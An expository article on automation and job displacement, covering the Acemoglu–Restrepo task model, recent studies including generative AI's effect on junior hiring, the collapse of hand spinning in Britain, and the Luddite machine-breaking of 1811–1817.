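# Automation and the displacement of labour, from the Luddites to AI

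## How machines displace labour and how the loss is measured

Automation is the use of machines or software to do tasks that people did before. It is usually called mechanisation when the machine is physical, such as a spinning frame or a tractor. Since the 1760s it has affected textile workers, farm labourers, factory craftsmen, telephone operators, clerks and assembly workers in successive waves. Since late 2022 generative AI, which produces text, images and computer code, has brought automation to office and professional work. The best-known workers to fight back were the Luddites, English textile workers who from 1811 destroyed machinery, either to stop its use or to put pressure on an employer. Historians call this machine-breaking.

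Living standards have risen enormously since the Luddites' time, but that does not settle what happened to the workers whose jobs machines took, how long they waited for something as good, or whether AI will follow the same course. In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes worried about "technological unemployment", which he said arose because people were learning to save labour faster than they were finding new uses for it. *Technology and Labor Markets* (Schmidt, Seegmiller and colleagues, 2025), a study of two centuries of invention, recalls his explanation. The most developed modern account of automation likewise compares the work that machines take over with the new work that appears.

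### Jobs as bundles of tasks

A job is a bundle of tasks, such as threading a loom or answering a call. Machines usually take over individual tasks and seldom whole jobs at once. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo built a model of automation on this observation, and *Tasks at work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2025) gives its fullest statement. The model starts from a list of all the tasks that production requires. A smartphone, in their example, needs design, chip-making, assembly, bookkeeping, advertising and delivery. Each task goes to whichever worker or machine can do it at the lowest cost. Automation happens when a machine becomes able to do a task that only people could do before, and does it more cheaply.

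When machines take over tasks that people did, demand for labour changes in up to three ways. It falls because people have lost those tasks, which economists call the displacement effect. It rises because cheaper production increases output and spending, and with them the need for people in the tasks they still do, which is the productivity effect. It also rises if new tasks appear that people do better than machines, as radiology did after the invention of X-ray equipment and app-based delivery did after smartphones. This is the reinstatement effect.

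For small changes in the model, a group's wage moves in exact proportion to the percentage rise in the economy's output minus the percentage of the group's tasks, weighted by value, that machines have taken over. So if output rises 2% while machines take over 5% of typists' tasks, typists' wages fall. Earlier models could not produce this result because they treated a robot as an improvement to capital in general, which in those models always raises everybody's wages.

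A tool that helps workers with tasks they keep, rather than taking those tasks over, can still lower their pay. If every carpenter gets a better hammer, carpentry becomes cheaper. If customers then want only a little more of it, most of the gain goes to them, and carpenters may earn less than before. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore object to calling a technology "augmenting" as though that guaranteed higher pay.

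### A worked example

In the simplest version of the model, each task receives a fixed share of spending, whatever its price. The labour share, the part of an economy's income that goes to workers, then equals the share of tasks that people do. The wage bill is that share multiplied by output.

Suppose an economy has 100 tasks, all done by people, with output and the wage bill each set at 100. Machines then take over 20 of the tasks.

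| Situation | Tasks done by people | Output | Wage bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the machines | 100 of 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Machines take 20 tasks, output rises 25% | 80 of 100 | 125 | 100 |
| Machines take 20 tasks, output rises 10% | 80 of 100 | 110 | 88 |
| The same, and 10 new tasks appear for people | 90 of 110 | 110 | 90 |

The wage bill stays level only if output rises by a quarter. If output rises 10%, the wage bill falls 12%. In the last row, ten new tasks, half the number automated, recover only two of those twelve points, because new tasks also add to the total, so labour now does 90 of 110 tasks, or about 82%. If output stayed at 110, it would take 120 new tasks, all done by people, to bring the wage bill back to 100. In the full model new tasks also raise output, so fewer would be needed, but more would be needed if machines did some of them.

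Losing the same number of tasks takes away a larger share of people's work in an economy that has already automated a good deal. If people had done only 60 of the 100 tasks to begin with, losing 20 would leave them 40, and output would have to rise by half to compensate.

The example assumes a figure for output, and most disagreement about automation is about that figure. It depends partly on how much cheaper the machine is than the worker. Suppose machines take over tasks that absorb 5% of national income. If they do them 30% more cheaply, productivity across the economy rises by about 1.5%. If they are only 2% cheaper, the gain is 0.1%, although workers have lost the same tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo call the second kind of machine a "so-so" technology, just good enough for employers to adopt but not good enough to create much work elsewhere.

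Job losses also depend on how strongly buyers respond to lower prices, which economists call the elasticity of demand. If a machine halves the labour in a yard of cloth, the industry must sell twice as much cloth to keep all its workers. Sales may well grow that much while most people own one shirt, but not once their wardrobes are full. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, note that an automating industry may therefore end up hiring more or fewer people for its remaining tasks. They add that its customers may spend their savings on other goods and create work there, though not necessarily enough to make up for the jobs lost.

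There is a serious argument that automation cannot reduce the wage bill. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that automation must raise the average wage if firms can get as many machines as they want at a constant price, all markets are competitive, and doubling every input doubles output. In the example, output would then have to rise by more than 25%. If it rises by only 10%, at least one condition fails, perhaps because firms cannot yet build machines fast enough and the owners of existing machines collect gains that would otherwise go to workers. I expect the conditions to hold better over decades than over years, which is one reason optimists and pessimists can both be right about the same machine.

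Even when the average wage rises, the people who lost tasks to machines may not benefit. When so-so machines take work from only one group, that group's real wage (what its pay can buy) certainly falls. Workers who have lost their own tasks also compete for other people's, which pushes down pay there.

### Why output per worker can rise while pay falls

Pay does not necessarily follow productivity, though many economists and politicians have assumed that it does. Acemoglu and Johnson call this assumption the "productivity bandwagon". The English economist David Ricardo was an early champion of the idea but abandoned it in 1821. The assumption overlooks the difference between average and marginal productivity. Average productivity is total output, including what machines produce, divided by the number of workers. Marginal productivity is the output one more worker would add, which employers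 consider when deciding whether to hire and how much to offer.

If a warehouse replaces 90 of its 100 pickers with robots and ships as many parcels as before, output per worker rises tenfold, but an eleventh worker might add almost nothing. The worked example has a milder form of this split. If the number of workers stays the same and output rises 10%, output per worker also rises 10%, but the average wage falls 12%.

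The Cobb-Douglas production function, the first that economics students learn, keeps the ratio between labour's average and marginal productivity fixed, so one cannot rise without the other. Automation changes this ratio, because the ratio is labour's share of the tasks.

A rise in marginal productivity does not automatically raise wages. Acemoglu and Johnson argue that workers also need the power to claim a share of the gain, through votes, unions or the chance of a better job elsewhere. Where they lack it, employers can keep most of the gain from new technology.

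US data broadly fit the task model. Acemoglu and colleagues sorted US workers into 500 groups by education, gender, age, race and whether they were born abroad, and estimated the share of each group's tasks lost to automation between 1980 and 2016. A 10% loss of tasks went with a 12% fall in wages relative to other groups and 8.2% fewer hours worked per person. A 10% gain in new tasks went with relative wages 8.5% higher and 26% more hours. Because these figures compare groups, they leave out any gains from cheaper production that all groups shared, so a 12% relative loss may have been a smaller loss in absolute terms.

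### Four kinds of harm

Historians and economists who ask whether machines hurt workers have variously measured dismissals, pay, openings for newcomers, and working conditions. Several famous disagreements arose because the researchers were measuring different things.

*What happens to workers at firms that automate* (Bessen, Goos and colleagues, 2023) looked for dismissals in Dutch records covering every private firm outside finance. Firms tend to spend on automation in bursts, so the study compared workers whose firms had these bursts at different times. After a burst, people already at the firm became more likely to leave it, and over five years they lost earnings equal to 9% of one year's pay. The losses were larger at smaller firms and among older workers. Workers had no such losses after their firms invested in computers.

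Almost all of the loss came from days without work. *Automatic Reaction*, an earlier version of the paper, reported little change in wage rates, so a study of hourly pay alone would have found almost no harm to Dutch workers. The economists also found that automation displaced far fewer people than mass layoffs do, and more gradually. All such figures should be read with caution, because a record that a worker left a firm does not by itself show whether the firm forced the worker out.

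Workers can also keep their jobs but lose income, a loss that counting jobs would miss. Between 1806 and 1820, the number of hand-loom weavers in Britain's cotton industry rose from about 184,000 to 240,000. Acemoglu and Johnson calculate that the weavers' real wages fell by more than half over the same period.

Automation can also harm people who never had the job. Economists distinguish incumbents, who already work in an occupation, from entrants, who would normally join it. An employer can stop replacing workers who leave without dismissing anyone or cutting anyone's pay, and the people it would have hired appear in none of its records. In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) tracked junior and senior employment separately, using the résumés of 65 million US workers at more than 280,000 firms. According to ProMarket, an online publication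 on economics and policy, they found that junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted generative AI while senior employment barely changed, and that slower hiring explained most of the fall.

ProMarket describes the same pattern in Sweden, where employers must generally dismiss the newest staff first and find it hard to remove established ones. Employment law therefore affects the kind of harm that workers suffer. The same technology might cause layoffs in a country with weak job protection and reduce the hiring of young people in one with strong protection. A researcher who counted only layoffs would rank the two countries wrongly.

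Automation can displace existing workers as well as new entrants. Schmidt and colleagues followed age groups through the US census as they grew older, and found that employment in heavily affected occupations shrank among incumbents too, with the steepest losses among the oldest. That makes sense if some of workers' knowledge is tied to the technology they trained on.

Working conditions are the hardest of the four to measure. The historian E.P. Thompson, in *The Making of the English Working Class*, described home weavers who chose their own hours and worked alongside their families, and who lost status when they became factory "hands". Earnings data would show no loss for a weaver who moved to a factory at the same weekly wage. Acemoglu and Johnson see a modern counterpart in software that lets managers watch employees minute by minute. Such monitoring may also weaken workers' bargaining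 position, in which case the loss of control later leads to lower pay.

### Exposure and time

Many studies, particularly of AI, measure exposure, the degree to which a technology could do an occupation's tasks, rather than measuring any of these harms directly. High exposure does not mean that anyone has lost a job. Schmidt and colleagues show both how useful the measure is and where it can mislead. They had a language model write descriptions of the tasks in each census occupation for every decade from 1850 to 2010, then had software compare the wording with that of patents from the same period. They treated a task as more exposed the more closely its description matched the patents.

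Occupations with high average exposure later grew more slowly or shrank. But of two occupations with the same average exposure, the one whose exposure was concentrated in a few tasks did better, because its workers could shift their time to the rest. Automatic switching took over nearly everything a telephone operator did, and the occupation collapsed. Software that files expense claims takes one chore from an academic economist and leaves more time for research. A single exposure score for each occupation would hide this difference. Patent records are also limited because they show what inventors devised but not which firms bought it.

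The measured loss also depends on when a study is done. Diffusion, the spread of a technology from first commercial use to general use, can take decades, and a study done early in that period will find little loss. One done very late may find that wages have recovered, but not necessarily for the same people. Acemoglu and Johnson cite the economic historian Joel Mokyr and two co-authors, who accept that the Industrial Revolution eventually raised labourers' wages but add that, by many estimates, this took longer than an average working lifetime.

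## Spinning machines and the loss of women's work, 1764–1834

Hand spinning was one of the first large occupations that machines wiped out, and nearly all spinners were women or children. They turned loose wool, flax or cotton into yarn for weavers to make into cloth. The historian Benjamin Schneider estimates in *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology*, a summary of his 2026 article in *Past & Present*, that about 700,000 people, or 8% of the British population, spun around 1770. Probably no occupation outside farming employed more.

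Most women who spun worked at home. A merchant's agent delivered the fibre, collected the yarn and paid by the amount spun. Humphries and Schneider (2018), in *Stranded spinsters*, describe women who fitted spinning around their housework, often stopped at harvest time and spun most in winter.

Spinning by hand was slow. Daniels (1920) describes the process for cotton in *The Early English Cotton Industry*. The spinner first carded the fibres, straightening them between two wire brushes, and drew them into a thick, loose cord called a roving. She then fixed the roving to a spindle and pulled it thinner with one hand while turning the wheel with the other, so that the spindle twisted it into yarn. She had to turn the wheel again to wind up each length before spinning the next, and this kind of wheel made only one thread at a time. Witnesses told a House of Commons committee in 1736 that it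 took four spinners to keep one weaver supplied, and the economic historian Joyce Burnette puts the number as high as ten.

Because yarn was scarce, spinners had some power over weavers, who resented it. According to James Ogden's *A Description of Manchester* (1783), weavers sometimes paid spinners more for yarn than their employers allowed them for it, and did not dare complain in case their looms stood idle.

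### The jenny, the water frame and the mule

James Hargreaves of Lancashire is supposed to have conceived the spinning jenny in 1764. It had a row of spindles and a sliding carriage that gripped all the rovings at once. The spinner pulled the carriage back to stretch the rovings, turned a wheel to twist them, and pushed the carriage forward to wind the yarn. These were the movements of hand spinning, carried out on many threads together. Jennies had eight spindles in 1767 and as many as eighty by 1784. Ogden writes that adults found the posture awkward but children of nine to twelve managed it easily. The yarn was too soft for the warp, the lengthwise threads that a loom holds tight, so weavers used it for the weft, the crosswise threads.

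Richard Arkwright's water frame, patented in 1769, made the stronger yarn that the warp needed. Rollers turning at different speeds stretched the roving, while a spindle continuously twisted and wound it. Arkwright built a water-powered factory at Cromford in Derbyshire in 1771. By 1775 he also had machines for carding and for making the roving, so machinery could do every step from raw cotton to yarn.

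Samuel Crompton's mule of 1779 combined the water frame's rollers with a moving carriage like the jenny's, and made finer yarn than either machine. People first worked it by hand in cottages. Factory owners later built much larger mules and drove them by water or steam.

Acemoglu and Johnson report that in the early 1700s Indian spinners, whom contemporaries regarded as the most productive in the world, needed more than 50,000 hours to spin 100 pounds of cotton yarn by hand. The mule of 1780 reduced this to 2,000 hours, a mule with 100 spindles to 1,000 around 1790, and power-assisted mules to about 300 by 1795.

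The machines also spread beyond cotton. The historian John Styles notes that by 1795 manufacturers had applied them to both main kinds of wool, to flax and to spun silk. Most British hand spinners therefore faced competition from machines within about thirty years of the jenny's invention, although wool and flax were harder to mechanise and continued to be spun by hand for longer.

### Machine-breaking and the inquiry of 1780

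In 1767 a crowd in Lancashire destroyed jennies, and Hargreaves moved to Nottingham. Some of the hostility came from weavers, who feared that with yarn so plentiful their employers would demand finer cloth for the same pay. Dorning Rasbotham, a magistrate near Bolton, answered them with a printed address, reminding them how spinners had treated them and how weavers had once opposed the flying shuttle, which sped up weaving and which they now used everywhere. Ogden, who favoured the machines, says that the address persuaded people to accept jennies up to a certain size.

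Wool workers rioted too. In July 1776 clothiers in Shepton Mallet, Somerset, tried out jennies in the town workhouse. According to Shepton Mallet Nub News, a local paper, workers from in and around the town broke in and destroyed them, and soldiers then fired on the crowd, killing one person and wounding six.

The largest attack came in October 1779, at the mill that Arkwright and his partners ran at Birkacre, near Chorley in Lancashire. Lancashire Past's *Birkacre Mill Yarrow Valley Country Park near Coppull and Chorley* (2020), a local history, describes the attack. On Saturday 2 October about 2,000 people attacked, and the mill's owner, his workers and some neighbours drove them off with guns. Two attackers died in the fighting and another drowned. On Monday the crowd returned, now 4,000 people with 65 guns, marching to a drum. They smashed all the machinery, piled the wooden frames against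 the walls and set fire to them. They also shot dead a mill worker who tried to reason with them. Soldiers arrived two hours later, too late to save anything. The partners put their loss at £4,400, and Arkwright gave up the lease.

His machines had been running for years before the attack, which Daniels blames more on war and food prices than on machinery. The American war had cut off much of the cotton trade's export business, and the earlier attack, in 1767, had also followed a trade crisis and a steep rise in the price of wheat. According to Saylor Academy's *Machine-Breaking in England and France*, the historian Maxine Berg gives more weight to the displacement of women's labour. The two explanations are compatible, since a slump explains the timing of a riot better than its target, and by 1780 the spinners had figures to show what they had lost.

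They put these figures to Parliament. After the riots, the magistrates and manufacturers of Wigan had promised to take the workers' complaints to Parliament and suspended the use of water- and horse-powered machines until it decided. The rioters therefore won a temporary halt, though Daniels sees no lasting effect. In April 1780 Lancashire's cotton spinners petitioned the House of Commons, the manufacturers petitioned against them, and a committee heard both sides in June. In the evidence, "d." stands for pence and "s." for shillings of twelve pence.

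| Subject | Spinners' side | Manufacturers' side |
|---|---|---|
| Pay at a single spindle | 3d. to 5d. a day, down from 10d. to 15d. sixteen years earlier | 3d. or 4d. a day in the previous year |
| Pay on a jenny | 4s. to 6s. a week, down from 8s. or 9s. | 2s. to 2s. 6d. a day |
| State of weaving | Many looms idle | Three times as many looms as ten years before, and work for more |
| Machine-made yarn | Worse than hand-made | Better, and as good as linen for many warps |

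The two sides agreed on little except what a woman earned at a spinning wheel, which makes this the most trustworthy figure in the inquiry. If the spinners remembered the old rate correctly, her daily earnings had fallen by about two-thirds.

The petitioners defended jennies of 24 spindles, which poor families could own, but asked for relief from Arkwright's patented machines, which belonged to the rich, so their complaint was partly about who would benefit from the machines.

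The committee sided with the manufacturers, who had warned that foreign competitors would use the machines if Britain did not, and the House agreed without opposition. Daniels thinks no other course was reasonable. Humphries and Schneider (2021) argue in *Gender Equality, Growth, and How a Technological Trap Destroyed Female Work* that the state tolerated mass unemployment among women partly because the same machines raised the earnings of male weavers.

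In the same year a booklet proposed taxing the machines because they were replacing workers. Schneider thinks this may be the first proposal for an automation tax. Parliament neither restricted the machines nor supported the people who lost work to them. A tax could have paid for such support, but it could hardly have saved hand spinning, because it would have had to offset a labour saving of more than nine-tenths.

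### Why Lancashire stopped resisting

Lancashire workers made no serious attempt to stop spinning machines after 1779. The historians J. L. and Barbara Hammond, whom Acemoglu and Johnson quote, explained in 1919 that growing trade soon absorbed the people the machines displaced, mainly into weaving. This was the productivity effect in a neighbouring trade. Cheap yarn made cloth cheap, buyers wanted far more of it, and until the nineteenth century weavers had to make all of it on hand looms.

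Weaving was easy to learn and cheap to start, and families could do it at home. By 1788 Britain had 108,000 hand-loom weavers in cotton. Historians call the years from about 1780 to 1800 the weavers' "golden age", when a weaver might earn as much as 40 shillings for a four-day week. A woman spinning at a wheel in 1780 earned at most about two and a half shillings in six days. The golden age was short, and weavers' pay collapsed in the following decades, but it lasted long enough to calm the anger in the cotton districts and to persuade many economists of the time that machinery would always be this painless.

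A Lancashire household could make up the wife's lost spinning money, and more, from the husband's loom, but a farm labourer's household in Suffolk or Gloucestershire usually could not. Resistance therefore continued outside Lancashire. Wykes (1978) describes hostility in Leicester in 1787 to a machine for spinning worsted, a yarn of long-staple wool, because workers feared for their jobs. In a 1794 text in Fordham University's collection of historical texts, protesters insisted that wool was different from cotton. Sheep grazed in every parish, so every market town had once had spinning to give out. A widow who had helped to keep her children by spinning now had to ask the parish for relief.

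New factories were little help to such women. Humphries and Schneider (2018) point out that the first mills stood beside fast rivers in a few remote districts, far from most spinners' homes. Mill wages in the 1790s were about twice what hand spinners had typically earned, but a married woman could not easily take a job in Derbyshire when her husband worked on a farm in Norfolk. Mill owners struggled to find workers, and many turned to orphans from the workhouses.

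### What happened to the spinners

Schneider's 2026 article is the first systematic attempt to measure the loss. Britain had no unemployment statistics, so he gathered more than 200 written sources that describe the work women could find. The three most important are Arthur Young's accounts of his tours of England around 1770, Frederick Eden's 1797 survey of the poor, and the 1834 replies of 1,563 parishes to the Poor Law Commission, a government inquiry into poor relief.

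Young found work for women widely available, and spinning in more than half of the places for which he gave information. Eden, who covered fewer places, still found only a handful where work was scarce or seasonal. By 1834, 34% of the parishes reported little or irregular work for women, 19% reported seasonal work (some reported both), and 14% reported no work at all. Schneider also compared the same places over time. Around 1770, more than 40% of them had spinning, and only one reported little or irregular work. In 1834, none mentioned spinning, and half reported little or irregular work.

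The mills did not provide enough jobs to replace those lost. At the 1851 census, the factory jobs created by the new machines employed less than 1% of the population, and men and boys held more than half of them. About 7.5% of the population would have had to find other work. The working paper *Technological unemployment in the British industrial revolution* (Schneider, 2023) dates the first effects to the 1780s and finds that they continued until at least the mid-1830s. For most spinners, the damage therefore came after the riots, as machines spread from cotton to wool and flax.

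These sources cannot show how many women were out of work at any time. The percentages are of parishes, not women, and a parish of fifty families counts as much as one of five hundred. Most spinners had worked part-time, so the 700,000 who lost spinning did not lose 700,000 full-time jobs. Many lost a winter income but kept their harvest work, and a modern survey might count them as underemployed. Farms were also hiring less by the 1830s, which must account for part of the 34%. The best evidence that the machines were a main cause is that a number of parishes mentioned the loss of spinning although the commissioners had not asked about it.

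Many economists and economic historians, including Joel Mokyr, doubt that technology has ever caused lasting mass unemployment. They point out that people had the same fears in the 1960s and that unemployment in rich countries did not obviously rise. In a passage that Acemoglu and Johnson quote, Mokyr and two colleagues wrote that the problem with factories in the Industrial Revolution was the poor quality of the work, not a shortage of it. That may be true of the people who got jobs in the mills, but most hand spinners never did.

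The timing counts against another objection, that women gave up paid work by choice because they preferred to keep house once their husbands earned enough. Humphries and Schneider show that spinning collapsed before men's wages had risen much, so families came to depend on one wage before it could support them. Spending on poor relief soared, and contemporaries widely blamed the loss of spinning.

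The sceptics are more convincing if they claim only that such cases are rare. Schneider calls this one atypical, because few occupations have been so large and few machines have raised output per worker more than a hundredfold in seventy years. But the loss of work lasted about half a century, and he thinks it was probably an important reason why women's paid employment in Britain did not return to its pre-industrial level until the 1980s.

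## The Luddite attacks of 1811–1817

The Luddites broke machines in the Midlands and North of England between March 1811 and April 1817, though most attacks took place within a single year. They worked in trades that the spinning machines had not affected or, in the case of cotton weaving, had made prosperous for a time. By 1811 all these trades were in difficulty. Britain was at war with Napoleon's France, and from 1807 the government used decrees called Orders in Council to blockade the ports he controlled. In 1809 the United States responded by closing its ports to British ships, and the Lancashire cotton and Yorkshire wool industries lost one of their main markets. The harvests of 1810 and 1811 were poor, so food prices rose as work became scarce.

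Workers in three regions took the name of "General Ludd", but they attacked different machines for different reasons. *Engines of Mischief* (Randall, 2006) traces these differences to the recent history of each trade.

### Nottinghamshire: cheap stockings from an old machine

Framework knitters made stockings and lace on the knitting frame, a machine that had been in use for two hundred years. Merchants called hosiers gave out the work and paid by the piece. Few knitters owned a frame; most rented one and owed the weekly rent even when they had no work.

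As sales fell, hosiers cut piece rates. During the boom years people from outside the trade had bought frames to live off the rents, and this had drawn in more knitters than the trade could now support. Some hosiers also turned to "cut-ups", stockings that workers cut from flat sheets knitted on wider frames and then sewed together at the back. A properly made stocking came off the frame already in shape. Knitters thought cut-ups shoddy and feared that they would ruin the trade's reputation. Cut-ups also needed less skill, so hosiers could give the work to women and barely trained apprentices.

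Knitters had used wide frames for years to make pantaloons, and nobody had objected. Hosiers were using this old machine to give trained men's work to people they could pay less, whereas in spinning a machine had taken over the work itself.

The knitters believed the law was on their side, and Luddite proclamations cited a charter from Charles II that allowed their company to destroy frames that made fraudulent goods. Early in 1811, in the village of Arnold, knitters broke into workshops and took the jack-wires out of frames making cut-ups, which stopped the frames without damaging them. According to Griffin's *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots*, they left the wires in local churches, to be returned when the hosiers improved their conduct.

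The hosiers did not give way at first. On 11 March knitters from the villages gathered in Nottingham to protest, and that evening a crowd at Arnold smashed at least fifty frames. More attacks followed, and on 26 March a meeting of hosiers recommended a return to the old rates for properly made stockings. The agreement held through the summer but broke down in the autumn, when trade worsened and hosiers brought more wide frames into use.

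Threatening letters signed in the name of Ned Lud then began to arrive. Workers had long used such letters in wage disputes, because they could state their terms without naming a negotiator whom a magistrate could arrest. One letter to the hosier George Rowbottom demanded full price and proper size, and included a drawing of a gallows. On 10 November a party attacked the house of a hosier named Hollingworth at Bulwell. Gunfire drove them off and killed one of them, John Westby. Roberts (2017), in *Rural Luddism and the makeshift economy of the Nottinghamshire Framework Knitters*, identifies Westby as a young widower with two small children. The rest of the party came back, forced their way in, smashed the furniture and every wide frame, and left the ordinary frames alone.

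Through the winter the knitters alternated between negotiating and breaking frames. Some hosiers published new rates, others ignored them, and the attacks resumed. The Nottingham corporation set up a secret committee with £2,000 to pay informers. "Ned Lud's Office, Sherwood Forest" replied by offering £2,000 for the names of people spreading false rumours about the frame-breakers. The corporation received so little information that it had to admit failure.

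The government responded with the Frame-Breaking Act. A 1788 law already punished frame-breaking with up to fourteen years' transportation (exile to a penal colony), but it was widely seen as a failure. On 14 February 1812 the Home Secretary, Richard Ryder, asked Parliament to make frame-breaking a hanging offence. One minister, Bathurst, thought peace would be "cheaply purchased by the forfeiture of a few lives". The poet Lord Byron spoke against the bill in the House of Lords, but it became law by early March.

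George Coldham, Nottingham's town clerk, opposed the Luddites but had warned Ryder that the new law would backfire. His informers had told him that they would stop helping if their evidence could hang a man. The courts could not use the law against the men tried that month, because their offences predated it, and it covered only machines used in the knitting trade. Randall judges it useless for securing convictions, though he thinks the threat of the gallows, together with more troops, changed the mood of the region.

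The knitters then turned to Parliament. A committee led by Gravener Henson collected signatures for a bill to regulate the trade. The bill reached the House of Lords, which rejected it in July.

### Yorkshire: the croppers and the shearing frame

In the West Riding of Yorkshire, the dispute was much more clearly about machines. Croppers finished woollen cloth by raising its nap, the loose surface fibres, and cutting it level with hand shears. The shears weighed forty or fifty pounds, according to Binfield's *Writings of the Luddites* (2004). Gig mills mechanised the raising, and shearing frames mechanised the cutting, so together they took over nearly all of a cropper's skilled work.

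Croppers had first fought the machines by legal means. A sixteenth-century law banned gig mills, and the croppers' union urged Parliament to keep it and other old trade regulations, but Parliament repealed them in 1809 after inquiries in 1803 and 1806. William Horsfall had installed shearing frames at his mill near Marsden in 1807, and from 1809 other large owners did the same. When trade collapsed, small workshops could not match the large mills' costs and reluctantly bought frames too.

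The attacks began on 22 February 1812 near Huddersfield. About a hundred men with blackened faces surrounded one workshop after another, broke the frames, and answered a roll-call by number before marching away. Later raids were mostly smaller. By early April nearly all the small masters who had bought shearing frames had lost them or taken them down, which left the big mills. On 9 April about 300 men wrecked Joseph Foster's mill at Horbury, causing damage estimated at £700.

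Two nights later the Luddites attacked William Cartwright's mill at Rawfolds, as the historian Richard Jones describes in *Yorkshire's Luddites* (*History Today*). Cartwright had slept in the mill for six weeks and had fitted stronger doors and spiked rollers, with vitriol ready to pour on anyone who got in. Five soldiers and four of his own workers were with him. Between 130 and 150 men met at a landmark three miles away and reached the mill at about half past midnight, which is why some accounts date the attack to 11 April and others to the 12th. They broke nearly 300 windows and hacked at the door for twenty minutes, while the defenders fired about 140 rounds. The attackers never got inside, and two of them, John Booth and Samuel Hartley, died of their wounds.

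The defeat showed that frightening small masters into giving up their shearing frames was not enough. As long as the fortified mills kept theirs, the small masters would have to buy frames again or lose their trade. Some croppers then decided to kill the mill owners. On 18 April somebody shot at Cartwright and missed. On 28 April four men ambushed Horsfall as he rode home from Huddersfield market, and he died two days later. After that the Yorkshire Luddites raided houses for guns more often than they attacked machines.

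### Lancashire and Cheshire: the power loom

Edmund Cartwright invented a power loom in the 1780s, but steam-driven looms could not weave coarse cotton at a profit until about 1811. The hand-loom weavers, whose earnings were already falling, saw at once that factories could take over their work. They too had tried other means, petitioning Parliament and going on strike in 1808. Soldiers shot two weavers dead at a meeting in Manchester, and the strikers won a 20% pay rise that they soon lost.

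Stockport manufacturers received threatening letters in February 1812. On 20 March men threw torches into William Radcliffe's loom factory, but the fire did not take hold. In April hunger turned these attacks into mass riots. Crowds seized food in Macclesfield one day and marched on Stockport's weaving mills the next. More than 3,000 people returned to a mill at Edgley, broke its looms and cut up the cloth on them. Two men dressed as women, who called themselves General Ludd's wives, led parties round the district to demand food and money.

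On 20 April the mill owners at Middleton, Daniel Burton and Sons, fought off a crowd with gunfire and killed several people. The crowd returned the next day with armed miners and burned down Burton's house. On 24 April rioters waited for the soldiers guarding a mill at Westhoughton to leave, then set fire to the building and its 170 looms, causing a loss of more than £6,000. The campaign against power looms ended with this attack.

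### Troops, trials and disputed numbers

Historians often show the scale of the government's response by comparing it with the war against Napoleon. Hobsbawm (1952), in *The machine breakers*, counted 12,000 troops against the Luddites, more than the Duke of Wellington took to Spain and Portugal in 1808. Other accounts give nearly three times as many, mostly because they include the local militias. Randall finds about 13,000 men under the three generals in the disturbed districts, close to Hobsbawm's figure. The militias, made up of part-time soldiers, added roughly 12,000 in Yorkshire and as many again in Lancashire and Cheshire.

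Several other counts also vary.

| Subject | Lower count | Higher count |
|---|---|---|
| Frames broken at Arnold, 11 March 1811 | 50, in Randall | 60, in Griffin |
| Men convicted at Nottingham, March 1812 | Five, in Randall | Seven, in Roberts and History Today |
| Rioters killed at Middleton | Five, in Randall's narrative | Seven, from his list of the dead by trade |
| Troops and militia, spring 1812 | 12,000, in Hobsbawm | About 35,000, an estimate that Randall cites |

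Roberts relies on William Felkin, a nineteenth-century historian of the trade, who estimated that about 1,000 frames were broken in the Midlands. Newspapers and magistrates recorded the incidents much better than the number of frames broken in each. They recorded 151 incidents between March 1811 and February 1812, only 27 of them outside Nottinghamshire.

Soldiers and mill guards killed between eight and ten attackers at Bulwell, Rawfolds and Middleton. The Luddites killed Horsfall and tried to kill several others. Far more people were hanged. A special court in Lancashire passed eight death sentences in May 1812, some for food riots. Another sat at York in January 1813. Benjamin Walker, one of the four men who had ambushed Horsfall, testified there against George Mellor, William Thorpe and Thomas Smith in return for his freedom. The jury took twenty minutes to convict them, and they were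 hanged 36 hours later. The authorities hanged fourteen more men on 16 January. Totals of Luddites executed often include all seventeen, but according to Jones the court also tried ordinary burglars, and few of its cases apart from Horsfall's murder and the Rawfolds attack were directly linked to machine-breaking.

Occasional attacks continued in the Midlands. The most serious came on 28 June 1816, when James Towle, a knitter from Basford, led a raid on a lace mill at Loughborough in which the attackers tried to kill a guard. Roberts counts seven men executed for the raid.

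### What the attacks won

The knitters won the most concessions. Nottingham's hosiers twice agreed to better rates in 1811, and some makers of black silk stockings raised pay by sixpence a pair. Derbyshire's hosiers gave way within about a week of the first attacks, and this largely confined the trouble there to the villages near the Nottinghamshire border. But the agreements were voluntary, so a hosier who ignored them could undercut one who kept them. Without a law, the knitters could punish him only by breaking more frames. Their own bill might have solved this problem, and its failure mattered more to them than the Frame-Breaking Act.

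In Yorkshire, the small masters did not put their shearing frames back that spring, but the large mills never stopped using theirs. In Lancashire, the rioters destroyed one weaving factory, and Burton's firm gave up its looms, supposedly because its insurers would not cover the damage. No manufacturer made a general promise about power looms.

A delay of a few years could still benefit workers. Hobsbawm cites an 1816 petition from Wiltshire, where shearmen had burned mills and hayricks in 1802. The petitioners said that Trowbridge had no gig mills or shearing frames during the war, but now had more every day. A man in his fifties might have finished his working life in that time. Hobsbawm also notes that many small employers disliked the machines as much as their workers did, so it is hard to say how much of any delay the workers caused.

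### Bargaining, rebellion or defence of custom

Hobsbawm wrote his essay against historians who saw the Luddites as desperate people lashing out at progress. He distinguished two kinds of machine-breaking. In "collective bargaining by riot", workers have no quarrel with the machine and damage it to force concessions from its owner. In the other kind, they want to keep a labour-saving machine out. The first made good sense for knitters, who worked in scattered villages, had no strike fund, and knew that a poor neighbour could take any work they refused. Breaking a frame hurt the hosier who owned it and stopped anyone from using it below the agreed rate. Coldham, the town clerk, wrote in 1814 that breaking frames was perhaps the most effective way to coerce hosiers who rented them out.

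The knitters' choice of targets supports Hobsbawm's description of machine-breaking as "collective bargaining by riot". They spared ordinary frames at Bulwell and published the names of hosiers who had agreed to their terms, which implied that those men's property was safe. But they also broke frames because women were working them. Roberts describes this as a war on fellow knitters as much as on hosiers, and the idea of bargaining makes it sound too respectable. The croppers were not bargaining at all, since no rate of pay would have reconciled them to the shearing frame. Hobsbawm allowed for this, but his phrase fits only one of the three regions well.

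E.P. Thompson saw the movement as political and argued that it "trembled on the edge of ulterior revolutionary objectives". There is evidence for this in the North, where men swore secret oaths, drilled on the moors and stole guns. One Yorkshire letter blamed the Prince Regent and the prime minister, Spencer Perceval, for the country's miseries. When an assassin killed Perceval in May 1812, a crowd in Nottingham celebrated with a band.

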